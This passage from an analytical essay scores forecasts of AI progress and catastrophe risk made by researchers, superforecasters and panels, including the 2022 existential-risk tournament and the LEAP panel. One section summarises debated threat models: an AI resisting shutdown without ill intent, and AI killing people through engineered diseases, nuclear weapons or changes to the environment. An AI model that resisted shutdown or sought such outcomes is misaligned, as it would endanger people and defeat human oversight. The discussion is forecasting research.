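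Alexander and Levermore both counted transcription as done by early 2023, a few years earlier than respondents who named a year had predicted, but neither yet counted reading aloud. In 2025 Nadine Lavan and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London found that listeners judged cloned voices to be human about as often as real ones. The listeners were members of the public, while the milestone required fooling an expert, so 2025 is an approximate date for reading aloud.

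The forecast for songs is harder to grade, because "good enough to reach the Top 40" is a judgement about quality, and reaching the chart also takes marketing. In November 2025 a track by an AI-generated country act topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, which takes only a few thousand sales. That month the streaming service Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from music made by people. On that evidence, 2026 was a very good guess. The researchers' forecast looks less good in the other version of the question, where the median researcher gave a hit song only a 27.5% chance within ten years.

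#### Bodies and games

The panel was too optimistic about laundry. Robots have folded clothes in company demonstrations since at least 2024, but there seems to be no public evidence of one that handles a shop's range of garments at an employee's speed. Progress is at least four years behind the forecast so far. The panel was also 90% sure that AI would have mastered Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, by 2022. When Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, this was the only one held with that much confidence that had failed. Nobody seems to have announced a win since. But few well-funded labs care about the game. Perhaps one of them could win within a year if it tried, and that ability would be enough for the task to count as feasible.

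Running is the exception. Someone grading the running forecast in 2025 would have called it far too optimistic, since the fastest robot in a Beijing half-marathon that April took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, the Associated Press reported, a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor ran the same distance in just over 50 minutes, faster than any person ever has. Its average pace was about 12 minutes per 5 km, and no human has run 5 km in under 12 and a half minutes.

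#### Which way the errors run

In early 2023 Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. AI has now exceeded their expectations most in mathematics, where their dates were too late by decades. Robotics has partly caught up, but the dates for handling objects were still several years too early, as were some for games. Most dates for language and sound were about right or slightly too late.

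Part of the reason may be that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result. A model can't practise folding laundry this way. In 2016 the researchers seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, so they placed the Putnam maths competition decades after folding laundry.

The 2016 respondents put their own job near the end of that ranking. Their forecasts for full automation of the AI researcher's work ranged from 80 years away, among those who had studied in Europe, to 124 years away, among those who had studied in North America. It is too early to judge those forecasts, but much of the work is mathematics and programming, where the panel's dates have proved too late.

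## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

AI Impacts' respondents filled in a short questionnaire, with no debate and no reward for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve on this. For several months in 2022, superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for disasters and for nearer-term events, argued about them in writing, and could win money for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and has since scored the first of the forecasts.

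Its leaders were Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

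### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Two summaries written with the institute give different counts of superforecasters and experts. Rose Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

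The superforecasters had earned the name on questions that mostly resolved within two years, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change in universities, think tanks and companies. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. One call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

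Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, about five million words in all.

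Every participant had to forecast the main existential risks and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. The institute counts 172 questions, while the economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59. The institute presumably treats each date as a separate question.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the organisers had set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for people whose short-run forecasts proved accurate. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

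Bonuses for accuracy are a weak incentive on questions about 2050 and 2100, because participants may not live to collect them, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The organisers had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could be settled quickly. They paid 500 people for accuracy and 500 for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the rest no incentive. Both paid groups did about equally well, and better than the unpaid one. But predicting superforecasters' answers produces accurate forecasts only where superforecasters are accurate, and nobody knows whether they are accurate about 2100.

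The tournament also did not pay participants for the figures that people quote from it, which are participants' own probabilities for long-run risks. Reciprocal scoring paid only for predicting other people's probabilities. In that respect the quoted figures are like survey answers, although they come from people who had typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

### What each group forecast

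The tournament used the institute's definition of catastrophe (over a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar reports these median probabilities that AI will be the cause:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
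| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is a little lower than the 5% from AI Impacts' survey, whose question also covered permanent loss of control. The experts' figure is the median of only 29 people, many of whom probably came from the movement most worried about AI.

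The experts in other fields were also more worried than the superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Nuclear specialists gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear war, and superforecasters gave 0.07%. But the two groups gave almost the same chance, about 0.004%, of extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid. Karger concludes that experts do not simply give higher probabilities to every unlikely event. Anyone can estimate a rate from the record of past asteroid impacts, and the groups' forecasts diverge on risks that have no such record.

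The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI. They thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The choice between the groups can matter a great deal in practice. In his paper, Clancy asks whether faster science is good for humanity if it also makes disasters more likely. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, told Karger that the results depended heavily on whose forecasts Clancy used. Karger advised trying both sets of forecasts and being unsure of any conclusion that changes between them.

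#### If advanced AI arrives

Some of the disagreement could be about when powerful AI will arrive. The experts expected an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Without that assumption, the same people had given a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their forecasts.

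That conclusion is shaky, because the two questions differ. The tournament question was about the probability that *AI* would cause extinction, while the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, was only about "the probability of human extinction". Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so if they read the later question literally, the assumption of advanced AI may have changed their forecast very little. The same doubt applies to the AI experts, whose answers rose from 2% to 6%, because 6% was also the all-cause figure for the experts as a whole.

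#### The people who best predicted others

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

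### The reasons each side gave

According to Hadshar's summary of the main arguments the teams wrote up, the two sides disagreed on several points, including how soon sufficiently advanced AI would exist. Those with low estimates doubted that adding computing power and data would be enough to keep improving models, and thought new breakthroughs might be necessary. They also noted that past forecasts of advanced AI had done badly. Those with high estimates answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted, and that AI able to improve itself could advance very suddenly.

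The two sides also disagreed about whether an AI could kill nearly everyone if it tried. The sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. These points are strong when extinction is defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The worried side listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that do not exist yet, and added that AI might need to succeed only once. Their best reply on remote communities was that an AI could kill people without looking for them, by using up resources they need or by changing the environment to suit itself, for example by making the planet colder.

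The sides also disagreed about whether AI would do such things. Sceptics said AI systems would have no ill intent, and an AI in need of resources might look for them in space. The worried side replied, as Omohundro had in the Edge collection, that an AI could resist shutdown without ill intent. Some feared that AI systems would fight one another for resources and that humans would be collateral damage.

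Finally, people disagreed about how humans would respond. The sceptics expected safety research to grow, with help from AI, and regulation to work. They thought nobody would hand over critical systems to software they knew was risky. The worried side expected safety research to lag behind development, and people to hand over control because it would be much more efficient.

Four years later, the worried side has the stronger case on the pace of progress. AI companies have also given their systems a good deal of autonomy, though mostly over ordinary work and within limits. The other points remain open, including whether AI could kill people in remote places.

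People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A general difference in outlook may therefore lie behind the separate arguments, with some people seeing civilisation as fragile and others as resilient. But Karger points out that the pattern could also reflect sound reasoning, because someone who expects powerful AI might expect it to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely.

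### Four months of debate

The debate barely changed either group's forecasts. Extinction from AI by 2100 was one of the few questions on which they came closer. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first round to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

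Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight on even that change, since the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety. Dropout could also have affected it. One commenter on the institute's announcement gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway, though that is hard to check.

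The quality of the discussions varied. Karger described exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stalled. Some participants blamed the format. One reported spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. This participant's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

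The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a better format with fewer people, bringing together 11 who were worried about AI and 11 who were not for about eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant about 30. Before it started, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% and the worried group's was 25%. In its account of the results, the institute gives their forecasts as 0.12% and 20%.

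Poor communication therefore seems unlikely to explain the stalemate. Karger, who followed both projects, thought that by the end of the smaller one participants largely understood each other's arguments. The organisers also asked participants to name near-term events that would change their minds. The most useful of the resulting questions could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

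The two groups in the smaller project agreed on some longer-run questions, which was unexpected. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the death of half of humanity along with a large fall in wellbeing. The thousand-year question covered more kinds of disaster than the question about 2100, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, many of the sceptics seem to think AI is dangerous but expect the danger to arrive much later. Karger attributed this to the groups' starting points, because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind how quickly humans wiped out other species after arriving.

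Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the facts. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI.

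This evidence fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is real and decades away. Someone with that belief would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because they are errors the tournament could check. And if distant deadlines make people careless, the sceptics could also have ignored inconvenient arguments.

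### The 38 forecasts with known outcomes

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores, for 38 questions on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons that had resolved by the middle of that year. Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The institute puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between a typical participant and a slightly better one, and the gap was not statistically significant.

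Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would rank around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Either expertise or effort could explain the gap, since participants had also spent far longer on the questions than the public had.

Individual participants, however, were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. By that standard, they were not tracking the truth on these questions. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant into roughly the top sixth if scores follow a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

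#### Why simple rules did so well

Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecast of no change is nearly unbeatable on those. Suppose there are 20 independent questions about events that each have a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this says 3% every time, while a simple rule always gives 0%. The chance that none of the events occurs is 0.97^20, or about 54%. In that case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009, so the rule scores better even though it is wrong about every risk. The forecaster's advantage shows up only when an event occurs, or over a much larger set of questions.

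Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly, so last year's figure or growth is a good guide to the next year's. Extrapolation is hard to improve on until the trend changes. The people who most want forecasts of existential risk are worried about such a change, so a rule's success between 2022 and 2025 is a poor reason to rely on it for 2100. But the same scores also give no evidence that individual participants can foresee a change in trend.

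### Four surprises in AI

The participants did badly on AI progress. The institute's results include three standard tests for language models, plus a contest in which the best young mathematicians compete. This table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
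| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Six very hard problems that require full proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. They should therefore be compared with 50%, because results land above a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. By that standard, the experts' forecast for QuALITY was good, and those for MATH and MMLU were too cautious, but not absurdly so. The superforecasters were far too cautious on all four questions. The Olympiad result badly surprised both groups, as progress in mathematics had surprised the AI Impacts panels.

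The experts did better on these four questions, but the questions are much weaker evidence than they seem. If the results had been independent, we could multiply the probabilities. Results this good on all four would then have had about a 1 in 32,000 chance according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts. But the rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all four. If the results rose and fell completely together, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts. Events that good forecasters give a 1 in 12 chance happen quite often.

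The truth is somewhere between those extremes, probably much closer to the linked case. The superforecasters made one serious mistake about how fast language models would improve, and it affected their forecasts on all four questions. That is a good reason to trust them less on the pace of AI, but a weaker reason to think that they are bad at forecasting technology generally or that the experts are good at it.

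Climate technology went the other way. Both groups expected more progress than there was, and the experts were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

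For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made the AI experts less wrong than the superforecasters and the climate experts more wrong. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about its speed, and AI happened to be the technology that sped up. If so, the AI experts' better scores were partly luck. Or they may have understood in 2022 what language models could become. It is hard to tell from four linked questions which explanation is right.

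*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI progress than about its dangers. The largest gaps were over AI's effects on the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. A participant who forecast every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about these effects. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk, as a later section discusses.

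### What the 2030 questions could show

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Several are about AI and its effects, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system, American spending on computer research, the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. Others cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and pandemics. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then.

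These questions are a better test than the first 38 in one respect, because eight years is long enough for a trend to change, so the simple rules should be less accurate. The institute also wants to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. It will have more outcomes to use, although the AI questions will again be linked to one another.

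Superforecasters and experts differed most clearly on question 51, which was whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Leaving the outcome to one philosopher's judgement is odd, but it avoids an argument over the definition. The superforecasters' 1% already looks too low after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

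If Bostrom says yes, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is substantial evidence in the experts' favour on the pace of AI. If he doesn't, we will have learned almost nothing about which group to believe, because the superforecasters will have given 99% to what happened and the experts 91%, a ratio of less than 1.1.

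## Repeated forecasts since 2025: the LEAP panel and the AI Digest survey

The 2022 tournament collected its forecasts over a few months and ended just before ChatGPT came out. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue until 2028. The panel answers new questions about AI roughly every month and returns to some old ones, which shows who has changed their mind.

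### Who is on the panel

When the first results came out in November 2025, 339 experts had answered at least one of the first three waves: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in the AI industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It chose computer scientists for their citations or highly rated conference papers, and economists mostly for their standing or their work on technology. It looked for industry experts who had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and it invited research staff at think tanks as policy experts. Twelve members came from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and invitees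 could recommend others.

The lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) had completed a survey. Most of the other members presumably joined through recommendations. Like AI Impacts, the institute has to worry about who didn't answer. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people it first set out to reach, and 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers so that the panel matches the original list on these and other traits. This barely changed the results, but it can't correct for a difference in opinion between, say, the company researchers who joined and those who didn't.

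Experts earn $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### A catastrophe and a smaller disaster

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

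| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Forecasts for at most one of the scenarios can be scored, because at most one will happen.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress. The LEAP experts gave a lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. LEAP draws on a wider range of professions, which may explain some of the difference.

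The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such a disaster by 2035 and 16% by 2031. This is only an approximation, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

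In 2022 the two groups differed by a factor of eight on extinction, but here they are strikingly close. They seem to agree that AI will probably do serious damage, and may disagree mainly about whether damage on that scale could grow until it kills billions. But different people answered in 2022, and superforecasters may have become more worried since then.

The next wave covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the gains that forecasters linked to rapid progress.

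### The same people nine months later

AI Impacts surveys a new list of researchers each time, so changes in its results from year to year partly reflect who answered. LEAP can follow the same people over time. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question from the first wave again nine months later.

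The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

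Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Nine months of news moved the superforecasters noticeably on this question, even though four months of debate in 2022 had barely changed their view of extinction risk.

Individual answers moved much more than the averages. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people remember exactly what they said nine months earlier. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so no one will be able to say who was right.

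The same wave included a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Its post gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so without the assumption the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

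### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute will settle questions with public data where they exist. For some other questions, it plans to ask the panelists themselves. For example, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

This method led to the project's best-known mistake. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported this as "a 23% chance" of a rapid scenario.

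A share of votes is not a probability. Three people with very different beliefs could all answer 23%:

- One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway.
- One gives rapid progress a 15% chance. If it happens, this person expects 80% of panelists to recognise it, and otherwise expects 13% to choose it by mistake. The average is 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 13%, or about 23%.
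- One gives rapid progress a 29% chance, expects 80% of panelists to recognise it, and expects nobody to choose it otherwise. The average is 0.29 × 80%, again about 23%.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't tell you his probability of winning. Another user, titotal, discussed the argument with the institute and later published a full explanation. The institute corrected both the paper and the post, which now report that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

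The institute chose this wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be counted and the forecasts scored against it. But the wording requires panelists to predict one another's votes as well as the progress of AI, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he mistakenly answered the simpler question of which scenario would come true. If the people who ran the survey could confuse the two questions, other panelists probably did too, so the 23% may mix both kinds of answer. In a later wave, the panelists who vote on whether AGI exists will also have forecast it, which gives them a small incentive to vote for their own prediction.

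Bouchard mainly objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario was so ambitious that it came close to AGI. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The robots might still look ambitious, although the programming no longer does.

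Another dispute concerned the summary of Wave 5. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post gave a very different impression of when AI would overtake superforecasters than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Precise wording can also exclude events that seem to fit. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

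### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published an accuracy report for LEAP yet, but several forecasts can already be checked. So far the panel has mostly underestimated AI, as both groups did on the institute's benchmark questions in 2022.

In the summer of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 19%. The median expert expected it to reach 31% by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 27%. It reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. The typical expert had given about a one-in-four chance to a score above 41%, so the experts' miss was mild.

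The median expert also expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Neither date has arrived, but the score more than doubled between April and December 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 75% years before 2030.

Scores on a programming test rose even faster. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the panel in late 2025 forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving 5 of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than it looked. The forecast was still poor, because a model reached the score expected in five years almost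 at once.

In Wave 8 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Stronger models have come out since, so 3.4 hours was probably too low.

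#### The Riemann hypothesis

The panel's biggest miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. The panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

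Forecasters with low estimates argued that the problems needed new concepts, which AI could not invent, and that people had solved only one in 25 years. Those with high estimates pointed to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. They also cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as a question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

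The proof came for a different problem, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the result as some 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, with no paper to explain them. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

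The forecast hasn't formally resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute requires credible reports from Clay that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution. A majority of five specialists must then agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, so the proof will probably meet that test.

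The Clay Institute responded in December with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute won't award the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The prize rules also require a wait of at least two years, and many panelists gave this as a reason for their low forecasts. But the forecasting question requires only a solution, not a prize, so some of them may have been forecasting the wrong event.

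If the answer is yes by the end of 2027, the median expert's three forecasts will get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The average, 0.54, is more than twice as bad as the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. One surprise at 10% proves little, since events given that probability should happen one time in ten. But the misses on benchmarks were in the same direction, and nine in ten experts had given the 2027 date less than a 45% chance.

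The launch post had used this question to show that the panel was much more cautious than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. On mathematics, his view now looks closer to the truth than the panel's. But company heads have been wrong too. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

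### The AI Digest survey

All the forecasts in a smaller survey already have scores. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed the subject. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from this. Only 38% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a chance that high.

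| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
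| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

#### Benchmarks

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with two nearly exact, two too low and one too high. Many forecasters extended the trend in past scores. On Cybench, some didn't, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

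The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. Forecasts made before that were well below the final result and later ones were somewhat above it, so the combined median landed almost exactly on it. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, and Epoch AI later measured o3 at about 19%.

Even so, these enthusiasts forecast the year-end FrontierMath score more accurately than the LEAP experts, who made their forecasts about six months later and expected 31%. LEAP had shown its panelists the lower starting figure of 19%, which may explain some of the difference. AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than those who expected them later.

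#### Revenue and public concern

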